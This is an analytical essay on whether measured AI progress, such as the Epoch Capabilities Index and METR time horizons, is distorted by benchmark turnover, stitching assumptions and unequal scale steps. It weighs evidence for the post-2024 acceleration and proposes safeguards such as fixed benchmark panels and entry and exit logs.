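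The method usually found real accelerations quickly. When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated.

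To check for false alarms, Ho and colleagues also generated data in which capability rose at a constant pace throughout. The method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of runs on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and on the period the data covered. They conclude that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further, but shouldn't be decisive on its own.

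A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a positive result fairly weak evidence. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. Someone who had thought an acceleration 50% likely would then think it 72% likely. At the lowest false-alarm rate in the experiment, 14%, the same person would move to 88%.

Some of the false alarms probably occur because the method fits the date where the two lines meet. In noisy data, a straight trend will often appear to bend somewhere by chance, and the method can put the break there. This would happen even if every model took the same tests. Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest that techniques designed for time series might do better.

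The experiment therefore tests the whole chain of steps, from incomplete scores on increasingly hard benchmarks to the final report of an acceleration. It doesn't measure how much turnover contributes, because it has no comparison in which the benchmarks stay the same. Turnover could account for much of the 38%, or the figure could be mostly due to noise in the models' capabilities.

The artificial benchmarks are also simpler than real ones. Their difficulty follows a straight line that Ho and colleagues set in advance, while people who build real benchmarks react to the models they see and would probably make harder tests sooner after a real acceleration. Nobody in the simulation abandons a benchmark because progress on it is slow.

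Random selection of benchmarks also makes stitching easier. In the simulation, an early model can have a score on a benchmark from years later, as long as the score is between 5% and 95%. These scores connect distant parts of the timeline. In real data, they exist only if someone tests an old model on a newer benchmark.

The amount of turnover in the simulation depends on the benchmarks' slopes, which Ho and colleagues do not state. A score lies between 5% and 95% when α(C − D) is between −2.94 and 2.94. In their example settings, capability rises by 0.35 units a year for ten years, and benchmarks start 0.5 units above the models.

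If every slope were 1, the filter would keep a benchmark's scores for models released up to 7.0 years before it and 9.8 years after it. Nearly every score would pass, and the simulation would resemble a fixed set of tests. If every slope were 4, the filter would keep scores only for models released between about eight months before the benchmark and three and a half years after it. The set of useful benchmarks would then change several times during the decade.

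Running the simulation once with each set of slopes would therefore give a first estimate of how turnover affects the false-alarm rate. A cleaner comparison would use the same slopes in two runs, giving every model a full set of easy and hard benchmarks in the first and only the benchmarks from its own period in the second.

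## Does putting all benchmarks on one scale remove the problem?

Putting all benchmarks on one scale removes part of the problem. An average score becomes misleading when its benchmarks change, because it counts 50% on an easy test the same as 50% on a hard one. Stitching benchmarks onto one scale involves estimating how hard each one is, so a change of tests doesn't have to look like a change in the models. But the scale can't include benchmarks that nobody recorded, and the size of its units depends on an assumption about how scores rise with capability.

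### How stitching works

Ho and colleagues start with the logistic formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), and a table of scores. They don't know any model's capability or any benchmark's difficulty or slope in advance, so they estimate all of these together:

1. They keep only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which leaves 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores.
2. As a first guess, they set every capability and every difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
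3. A computer adjusts these numbers until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. A mild penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.
4. They fix one benchmark as the anchor. WinoGrande gets difficulty 0 and slope 1, and everything else is relative to it.

The fit needs an anchor because many sets of numbers give the same predicted scores. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, since only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. So does halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope. The anchor sets the zero point and the size of a unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for the Celsius scale. Other choices of anchor changed the estimates very little.

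With two values fixed, the fit estimates 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, or about one for every five scores. It uses no release dates or information about computing power, so nothing in the fit forces newer models to rank above older ones.

The current Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula with a different fitting procedure, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. It gives a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark instead of a single best estimate. It also requires at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks.

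### Two models that connect two tests

Suppose four models have taken an old benchmark, a new one, or both.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| W (earliest) | 50% | no score |
| X | 73% | 12% |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z (latest) | no score | 88% |

The old benchmark is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. W, X and Y then have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, the logits of their scores on that benchmark.

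X and Y connect the two tests. They are 1 unit apart in capability but 2 logits apart on the new benchmark, so its slope is 2. Y scores 50% on it, so its difficulty equals Y's capability, 2. Z scores 88%, which is 2 logits. Dividing by the slope puts Z 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty, so Z's capability is 3. W and Z are therefore 3 units apart, although they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists such comparisons among the index's main features.

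If Y were the only model that had taken both tests, the new benchmark's difficulty would still be 2, but its slope would be unknown. Z's capability would be 4 if the slope were 1, and 2.5 if the slope were 4.

If X had taken only the old test and Y only the new one, the scores could not determine the distance between W and Z, because adding 10 units to Y, Z and the new benchmark's difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged. The computer would still produce a number for Z. In the version by Ho and colleagues, that number would come from the penalty on large values. The current index has no such penalty on capabilities, so the range of plausible values for Z should be very wide.

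### What stitching repairs

In a stitched index, GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős would not look like a collapse in capability. The model's other scores largely determine its capability estimate, so the main effect of the 3% is a very high difficulty estimate for the new benchmark.

A saturated benchmark can also stay in the data, because it still separates weaker models and its near-perfect scores have little influence on strong models' estimates. The people compiling the data no longer have to choose between measuring old models and measuring new ones.

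Stitching can also recover a pace of progress that average scores don't show, as in the earlier calculation, where the average stayed at 58% however fast models improved. This works only if enough models were tested on both the outgoing and incoming benchmarks.

The single number predicts other results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit by Ho and colleagues accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

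### Deleting benchmarks at random

The measured trend could still depend on which benchmarks are in the data. To check this, Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random fraction of the benchmarks. They don't state how large the fraction was. The median pace across the 100 fits was 0.54 units a year (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64), compared with 0.55 in the main fit.

This is good evidence that one or two odd benchmarks do not create the trend. It doesn't test for systematic selection, because a random subset of a skewed collection is usually skewed in the same way. In the earlier example of ten investment funds, if we delete two open funds at random from the database, the remaining ones still have an average return of 8%, although the average across all ten is 2%.

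Random deletion is also unlikely to remove a whole family of similar benchmarks. If a quarter of the tests are about mathematics, most random selections will still contain many of them. The fit doesn't account for such families. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

Changing the date range moved the result further. The main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards, and adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the pace to 0.42 units a year, just below the range from the random deletions. This doesn't prove a selection effect, because progress may really have been slower before 2023. But it shows that the interval of 0.43 to 0.64 leaves out some of the uncertainty about which data to use.

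A test for systematic selection has to remove benchmarks that share a relevant feature, such as age, subject or who reports them. The comparison between benchmarks that developers report and ones they don't was a limited test of this kind, because nearly all the unreported benchmarks were recent.

### Benchmarks with low scores, few links or no scores

The newest benchmarks are difficult to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve.

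Suppose a model with a capability of 2.65, their estimate for GPT-5, scores 2% on a new benchmark. The logit of 2% is −3.9, so the benchmark's difficulty is 2.65 + 3.9/α, which is 3.6 if the slope α is 4 and 4.6 if it is 2. At 0.55 units a year, that difference is almost two years of progress. A handful of scores between 0% and 3% is hardly enough to determine which slope is right.

This error should shrink once later models score higher and reveal the slope. Until then, it mostly affects claims about how far the hardest benchmarks are above the models' abilities. Estimates of those abilities depend more on tests where the models score in the middle range.

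Faulty questions can cause a similar error at the top of the curve. If they keep every model below 84% on a benchmark, fitting a curve that approaches 100% will make the benchmark seem harder than it is. The people compiling the scale can set a lower ceiling for that benchmark, but first they have to find the faults.

The data linking old and new tests are also sparse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilt the index with four skills instead of one and included people as test-takers. Its table of scores was 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. The table was emptier than Epoch's partly because it listed each reasoning setting of a model separately, but some results were missing altogether. Eight old question-answering benchmarks had no results for any model released after mid-2024, so the position of current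 frontier models on that skill was guesswork.

With so few scores, repeated runs of the four-skill fit gave different answers. The team got the runs to agree on the four skills by adding assumptions, including that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, and improves more if more time has passed. This assumption is sensible for placing a model with few scores, but a trend calculated from the result will partly reflect the progress the team assumed. Epoch's index doesn't make this assumption, and it has fewer numbers to estimate because it fits only one skill. Its data is still uneven, because Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models and covers smaller ones less consistently.

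The four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-skill version, by about 30 times the uncertainty in the difference. Part of this improvement probably comes from including people, because most people find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Models also differ from one another. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. An index that gains several hard programming tests will therefore favour models good at programming, even if every difficulty is estimated correctly.

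The fit can't include benchmarks that have no recorded scores. If a neglected benchmark has only old scores, the formula can predict newer ones, but the prediction may be wrong for the same reason the benchmark was neglected. Suppose models with a capability of 1 scored 60% on a benchmark with slope 1, and people then stopped reporting it. The formula predicts that a model with a capability of 2.65 would score 89%. If people stopped because newer models still scored 60%, that prediction is too high, and the fit has no newer scores to correct it.

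### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, published in August 2026. Saying that progress is steady or speeding up requires an interval scale, which is a scale with equal steps. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores can rank models, but they don't measure the differences between them on such a scale. The index gets its step sizes from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with slope 1, the curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth 1 unit and a rise from 27% to 88% worth 3.

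A different scale can fit the same scores exactly. If K = e^C and H = e^D, then σ(C − D) equals K/(K + H) for a benchmark with slope 1. The table shows each year's new frontier model on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.

| Year | Score | Capability as C | Capability as K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 27% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 73% | 3 | 20.1 |

Progress happens at a constant rate on the first scale and speeds up every year on the second. Both scales predict identical scores, so benchmark results can't be used to choose between them. The second scale also has a natural meaning, because doubling K doubles the odds of a correct answer.

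Lewis considers the choice between common curves a fairly minor issue. A model's value on the index correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank, so most reasonable curves would give a similar broad picture. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifts and stretches. Under this assumption, a rise from 12% to 27% must take as much capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark is about programming, science or images.

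Suppose models gain exactly 1 unit of capability a year, and a benchmark contains many moderately hard tasks and a few very hard ones. The frontier score rises from 12% to 50% in the first year and then takes three more years to reach 88%. The score has risen 4 logits while capability has grown 4 units, so a logistic curve with slope 1 fits both endpoints. On that curve, the rise from 12% to 50% and the rise from 50% to 88% each equal 2 units. The models therefore appear to gain 2 units in the first year and about 0.7 units a year after that, even though they gained 1 unit every year.

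*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* discusses the hope that, in very large collections of tasks, such errors may largely cancel out if many benchmarks with unrelated quirks overlap. They won't cancel if benchmarks from the same period share the same quirk. Lewis thinks this is a serious risk because benchmark authors design tests, and compilers choose them, to distinguish among current and upcoming frontier models. If authors' habits change, the index can bend even when the pace of model progress stays the same. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks let the fit detect a change in the curve's steepness alone, but not a change in its shape.

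Without the assumption of a shared shape, each benchmark could have its own rising curve. The scores would then determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

A compiler could also tighten the assumption by using only benchmarks with the same slope, so that one unit of capability always multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Lewis accepts that this would give equal steps, but only in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but few people would call the first person 50% better, or calculate the ratio of their abilities from the odds.

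### School tests have the same difficulty

School test designers have long faced this problem. A single mathematics test can't measure both eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds well, because it would be too hard for the first group or too easy for the second. To follow learning across the school years, they link tests of increasing difficulty, for example by giving neighbouring age groups some of the same questions. This is called vertical scaling, and Lewis describes it as the closest parallel to the Epoch index in human testing.

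He describes the record of vertical scaling as "nightmarish". Depending on the method, the scale may shrink or expand as children get older, so the same children can seem to improve rapidly in one analysis and level off in another, with little evidence about which is right.

Small errors can have this effect because they multiply from one link to the next. If each link overstates the next test's units by 10%, a real gain of 1 unit appears as 1.1⁴, or 1.46 units, after four links. If each link understates them by 10%, the same gain appears as 0.9⁴, or 0.66 units. Children who learned at a constant pace would seem to speed up by almost half or slow down by a third. Epoch fits all its benchmarks together rather than one link at a time, which uses the data better, but a consistent error in the shape of the curves could still build up over a long series of tests.

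The school specialists also have much more data. Lewis points out that a bank of test questions may have hundreds of items, each answered by thousands of people. The index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and it reduces each benchmark to one score per model. AI is easier to study in another respect, because researchers can run an old model on a new benchmark as long as they still have access to the model. They can't go back and give a fourteen-year-old a harder test at age eight. Lewis agrees that data on AI could in principle become far better than data on people.

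### How well do the replies answer the objection?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and says that a value means nothing on its own. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Other quantities don't have to be linear in index points. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

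This explanation rules out some misreadings, such as treating a model at 150 as 15% more capable than one at 130. It doesn't show that the steps are equal, because nobody has a separate measure of how impressive an improvement is. The FAQ also says that changes in the slope of a trend indicate faster or slower progress, which is true only if the steps are equal.

As a rough check, the scale doesn't match people's impressions well. Ho and colleagues put the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and that between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet many people found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is because there were more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or because sparse data make the early estimates unreliable. Lewis argues more simply that the sizes of the gaps come from the modelling assumptions, so there was never a reason to expect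 them to match impressions. Impressions are too vague to settle this, but they don't support the claim of equal steps.

A second reply is that the results do not depend on the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped linear curve, which rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat beyond that. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

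This is reassuring about the order of the models and the broad trend. But it supports the objection too, because we can't tell from the data which curve is right, and the two give different step sizes. On the logistic curve, a rise from 88% to 98% takes almost five times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 60%, while on the straight line both rises take the same amount. The comparison also doesn't test the main assumption, that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, because both versions make it.

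In a reply on LessWrong, where he also posted *General capability*, Lewis agrees that models tend to improve on many kinds of test together, which gives "more capable" some general meaning. He also accepts that people can roughly judge which of two gaps is larger when the difference is big. A large gain on the index over several years is therefore fairly safe evidence of a large improvement. A claim that the pace rose by a quarter from one year to the next is much less secure, because a modest change in the benchmarks' curves could produce it.

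A commenter on the essay wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. The commenter names no one and gives no details, so the comment is weak evidence of a consensus. But it fits what the builders have published. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and they call the work an early attempt in their summary. Even a full consensus would not show how large the distortion is in any given period. Measuring that requires comparing the benchmarks in use before and after a particular change in the trend.

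## Is the acceleration measured since 2024 an effect of new benchmarks?

New benchmarks could explain part of the acceleration, but probably not all of it. Several measures show AI progress speeding up in 2024, around the time many harder benchmarks came out.

Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the capabilities of frontier models, and the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the doubling they require to count a change as an acceleration, and their method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations with steady progress. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the break moved to mid-2024 and the ratio fell to about 1.7.

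In a later analysis with data back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In its latest figures, from September 2026, Epoch AI divides models by type instead of by date. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

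METR's time horizons show a similar change. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, they doubled every 7 months over the period since 2019, but every 4 months since 2024. METR's original report had already mentioned a possible speed-up, but only six data points supported it, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*. Epoch AI dates the change in METR's series to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%.

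| Measure | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units a year, before and after April 2024 | 0.352 | 0.689 | 1.95 |
| Epoch index points a year, before and after April 2024 | about 8 | about 15 | 1.9 |
| Epoch index points a year, by type of model | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| METR doubling time, since 2019 and since 2024 | 7 months | 4 months | 1.75 |

### The break came before reasoning models

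Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for a real cause, but the acceleration is dated to April 2024, five months before the first one. This could be because the trend was fitted with two lines that have to meet. Such lines can't show a sudden jump, so they meet at an earlier date. In Epoch AI's latest fits, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

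However, models without reasoning also seem to have sped up. Their highest score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or 1.3 points a year. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 had raised it to 137.6, a pace of about 11 points a year. Either harder tests or better training could explain why scores rose faster for both types of model.

The slow pace measured up to April 2024, 1.3 points a year, depends heavily on GPT-4's value. Epoch's 90% interval for that value is 120.8 to 130.1. If it were 120.8, the pace would have been about 6 points a year.

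### Many new benchmarks appeared at the same time

Gregory Lewis proposes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that new benchmarks may explain the measured acceleration. Around the time reasoning models arrived, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models should be best at.

The arrival of new benchmarks closely matches the timing of the acceleration. Of the 39 benchmarks for which Ho and colleagues give release dates, 17 came out before 2024. The first of the other 22, a computer-use test called OSWorld, came out on 11 April 2024, the same month as the break. But the new tests are more varied than Lewis's description suggests, since they also cover story writing, video and geography.

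New benchmarks could distort the trend in two ways. First, they could change the size of the unit. If the new benchmarks have steeper slopes and the fit doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will look faster.

Second, they could change which skills the index measures. Suppose models gain 0.35 units a year in knowledge throughout. They also gain 0.35 units a year in reasoning until 2024, and 0.8 units a year after that. The measured acceleration then depends on the tests:

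| Tests used | Pace before 2024 | Pace after 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% knowledge throughout | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Half knowledge, half reasoning throughout | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 90% knowledge, then 90% reasoning | 0.35 | 0.76 | 2.2 |

In this invented example, models' reasoning does improve faster than before. But someone who changed the tests in 2024 would report that the pace of AI progress in general had more than doubled.

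### Newer benchmarks have steeper slopes

Lewis used Epoch's code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Epoch's fit includes a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero, and without that penalty the ratio rose to about 2.

These ratios limit how much the slopes could explain. If the fit ignored slopes, a 1.5-fold increase in slope would make steady progress seem 1.5 times as fast. Dividing the measured acceleration of 1.95 times by 1.5 would still leave a real acceleration of 1.3 times. Slopes would explain the whole change only if they had doubled and the fit had missed the increase entirely. The fit does estimate slopes, so it should correct for much of the increase if enough models have taken both old and new tests.

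The penalty could still exaggerate the acceleration. Suppose the newer slopes are really twice as steep, but the penalty reduces the ratio to 1.5. To predict the same scores, the fit would stretch the gaps between later models by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33, relative to the gaps between earlier ones. An apparent acceleration of 1.95 would then correspond to a real one of about 1.5. This is only a rough calculation, because Lewis reports the slopes without the penalty but not the trend. He thinks the penalty probably matters little.

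Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". We would also see steeper new benchmarks if the index estimated the slopes correctly and the acceleration were real. He adds that many older benchmarks may look less steep only because most of the models in the data score near the maximum on them. His comparison also uses a simple average and an arbitrary cut-off at the start of 2024, and he looked up some missing release dates himself.

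Ho and colleagues randomly deleted benchmarks to check whether the overall pace depended on a few of them. They didn't check whether the break did, so the deletions don't settle the question either.

### Mathematics sped up, but WeirdML did not

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same break in four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

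For each measure, Epoch compared eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. Three measures showed strong evidence of an acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these three best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

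This is better evidence of a break than the two joined lines, because each trend is tested on data that weren't used to fit it. Epoch also filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, and the broad conclusions held. But good predictions don't show what caused the break, because a bent line would predict later scores better than a straight one even if new benchmarks had caused the bend.

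The three measures also overlap, though METR's tasks are largely separate from the other two. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, all of which also feed into Epoch's main index. Its advantage is that it estimates a slope for each question instead of one for each benchmark.

Lewis thinks the mathematics results fit his explanation. MATH Level 5 is the only one of the main tests from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the later tests. He also sees a smaller bend in mathematics than in the main index, which would make sense if the slopes had changed less there. But the later tests are 1.4 to 1.7 times as steep as MATH Level 5, about the same as the 1.5 he found overall, so his explanation gives no clear reason for a smaller bend. He admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see.

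WeirdML supports Lewis better. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of an acceleration. WeirdML came out in January 2025 and older models were run on it afterwards, so old and new models were measured on the same tasks, which avoids turnover. Lewis treats it as a partial control because his explanation predicts no acceleration when the tests don't change.

Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. There is also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could be hard to detect. The report appeared four months before Lewis's essay and doesn't address his argument about slopes.

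Epoch accepts part of the point about skills. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. But WeirdML also involves programming, so subject alone can't explain the difference.

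### METR's suite joins short tasks to longer ones

METR's series shows a similar acceleration without using Epoch's index, but Lewis argues that the two share a flaw. The easiest quarter of METR's suite consists mostly of SWAA, a set of single-step software tasks, and most of the rest comes from HCAST, a set of longer programming tasks. The share of tasks that models complete rose linearly until around 2024, when it reached about 25%, close to where the single-step tasks end, and then rose faster.

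For example, suppose models gain one unit of capability a year. Suppose also that going from failing most tasks to solving most of them takes four units on the short tasks and two units on an equal number of longer tasks. The models' score then rises twice as fast on the longer tasks, even though the models improve at a constant pace. Each rise of about 6 percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, so the doubling time halves.

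Lewis expects longer tasks to separate models more sharply because every step has to succeed. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 54% (0.97²⁰).

However, chains of steps alone would produce only a small bend in the time horizon. The table shows how reliable each step must be for a model to complete half of all tasks of a given length, if the steps succeed or fail independently.

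| Steps in the task | Success needed on each step | Logit of that success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 93.3% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 7.3 |

If the logit rises by 1 a year, the first tenfold increase in length takes 2.6 years and each of the next two takes about 2.3. The pace therefore rises by about 13%, whereas shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 4 raises it by 75%. To explain a rise that large, the short tasks would also have to differ from the longer ones in some other way. For example, strong models might fail some of the short tasks for reasons that have little to do with capability.

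There is some evidence of such a difference. Lewis notes that METR's curves predict more successes on short tasks than models achieve, and that METR's original paper found a steeper trend when it used HCAST alone. He also describes an odd result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon falls by about 25% if all its failures on short tasks are changed to successes.

This happens because METR fits one curve to all of a model's results. A few failures on short tasks make the curve flatter, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length than it would without them. The short tasks therefore affect estimates for much longer ones. But a fall of 25% is only 0.4 doublings, or less than two months of progress at one doubling every four months.

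### METR changed its tasks in January 2026

METR replaced its suite with version 1.1 in January 2026. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the new version has more tasks that take people a long time and leaves out flawed tasks from the old one. METR measured some models on both versions, so any difference between a model's two results comes from the measurement, not the model.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Lewis's essay from August gives 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, close to the original figure, so the two changes together had little effect on this model's result.

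One model's results aren't enough to tell whether the trend changed, because the trend depends on the gaps between models. Costa compared seven models and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one. If Claude Opus 4.5 fits that pattern, a model with a 10-minute horizon on the old version would have a horizon of about 5.5 minutes on the new one. The new suite would then make progress look faster mainly by giving weaker models shorter horizons.

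METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about four months (122 days) in earlier estimates. The new figure also includes newer models, so we can't assume that the change of suite explains the whole difference. Using Costa's ratio of 1.21, a doubling time of 89 days on the new suite corresponds to about 108 days on the old one, which would mean the new suite accounts for a little over half of the difference. Costa's 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39 gives a range of 91 to 124 days, so the suite's share could be anything from almost none to all of it.

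Changing the tasks can make the same models' progress look faster. But the acceleration was already visible on the old suite, so the January 2026 change can't have caused it. A 21% stretch is also much smaller than the 75% difference between doubling times of 7 and 4 months.

### Which observations could separate the explanations?

The strongest evidence for a real acceleration comes from tests that didn't change. On ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and a preview of the company's o3 scored 75.7% that December. New benchmarks can't explain that difference. But ARC-AGI-1 tests reasoning, and OpenAI had trained the preview on some of its public puzzles, so the higher score doesn't show that progress also sped up in other skills.

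Running models from before 2024 on later benchmarks would test whether the index uses the same unit for both periods. Suppose the index puts two early models 0.35 units apart, about a year of progress at the old pace, and gives a new benchmark a slope of 2. The logits of their scores on that benchmark should then differ by 0.7. If they differ by 1.4, the actual slope is 4, and gaps between later models estimated from this benchmark are twice as large as they should be. If the differences match the predicted ones on most of the new benchmarks, Lewis's concern about slopes becomes much weaker.

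This test needs both benchmarks with some easy questions and old models that researchers can still run. Models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2 from July 2023, are the safest choice.

Refitting the index without the mathematics and programming tests, or with only the tests from before 2024, would help to show whether the acceleration depends on the choice of skills. Lewis didn't refit it on earlier or later tests because removing data adds noise, which can hide a real change. If the acceleration remained after refitting, that would count against his explanation, but its disappearance would prove little because noise could be the cause.

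A similar check for METR's series would score models from both periods on the longer tasks alone. If the join between short and long tasks caused the bend, the resulting line should be straight. But early models fail most of the longer tasks, so their part of the line would be imprecise.

Future progress could also provide evidence. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the current pace to rapid growth in reinforcement learning and expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizable share of computing power. If progress slowed then, while new benchmarks stayed equally steep and covered the same skills, the tests would be an unlikely cause of the slowdown. A slowdown that came only when researchers stopped introducing steeper tests would support Lewis.

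## How can a trend dataset be protected against turnover effects?

The most direct protection is a fixed panel of benchmarks. The dataset's compiler publishes the list of benchmarks, a testing schedule and a formula for the trend before seeing any results. The compiler then tests new models on every benchmark, including saturated ones and ones that nobody else reports any more. Because no benchmark is dropped, the scores can't influence which ones remain.

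The list of benchmarks can still be skewed. A panel of the most popular benchmarks of 2026 would include some that became popular partly because scores on them were rising. A random sample of all the benchmarks published that year would avoid this, but it would still consist mostly of tests designed to be hard for the models of the time.

A trend dataset can follow a fixed set of benchmarks, including those that later fall out of use. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) used this design for investment funds in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*. They tracked funds that existed at the end of 1976, whether or not they survived. When a fund merged into another, they calculated its return from the terms of the merger instead of dropping it. A benchmark panel needs a similar rule for tests that are corrected or replaced. For example, the compiler could score several models on both the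 old and new versions.

The main drawback of a fixed panel is that it becomes less representative as it ages. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, studied eight years of household purchases of food and other everyday goods. By the final month, only 32% of spending went to products that people had also bought in the first month. The IMF similarly warns, in its guidance on import and export prices, that where producers replace models quickly, following the original ones for a long time depletes the sample.

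A compiler can reduce this problem by starting a new panel every year and continuing the old ones. With 20 benchmarks in each panel, testing one model on all five panels in the fifth year would take 100 benchmark runs. The compiler could run saturated benchmarks less often, since their results are fairly predictable. After three years, models might have saturated 9 of a panel's 20 benchmarks, improved on 6 and made no progress on 5. A dataset that drops neglected benchmarks can't show how many saw no progress.

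### Keep a record of what leaves

A compiler who wants to be able to change tests can publish a log of every entry and exit. For each entry, the log should record the date, the reason, the frontier score at the time and any models that the benchmark's authors used to filter the questions. For each exit, it should record the date, the last scores, the number of models tested in the final year and whether the benchmark was dropped because of saturation, flaws, cost or lack of interest. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that authors set out how they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark at the time they design it.

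*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which uses benchmark scores to estimate how far AI could change different industries, proposes a rule for replacing benchmarks. Once the top five models average more than 90% on a benchmark, the rule removes it at the next annual update. Replacements must differ from the tests already in the index, be validated by an independent laboratory and correlate with performance on real work.

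The rule is clear enough for outsiders to check, but a fixed threshold can fail on a faulty benchmark. The proposal describes SWE-bench Verified, with a score of 80%, as approaching the limit. If faulty tests kept every model below 84%, as OpenAI's audit suggests they might, the average could never reach the 90% threshold and the benchmark would stay indefinitely. A log therefore needs a way to record removals for flaws as well as for high scores.

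Keeping a retired benchmark's data matters as much as recording its exit. CRSP, a provider of financial data, keeps closed funds in its database of US mutual funds to eliminate survivorship bias. In January 2026, the database listed 74,991 share classes, which are versions of a fund with different fees or conditions. Of these, 45,070, or 60%, were no longer active (CRSP, 2026).

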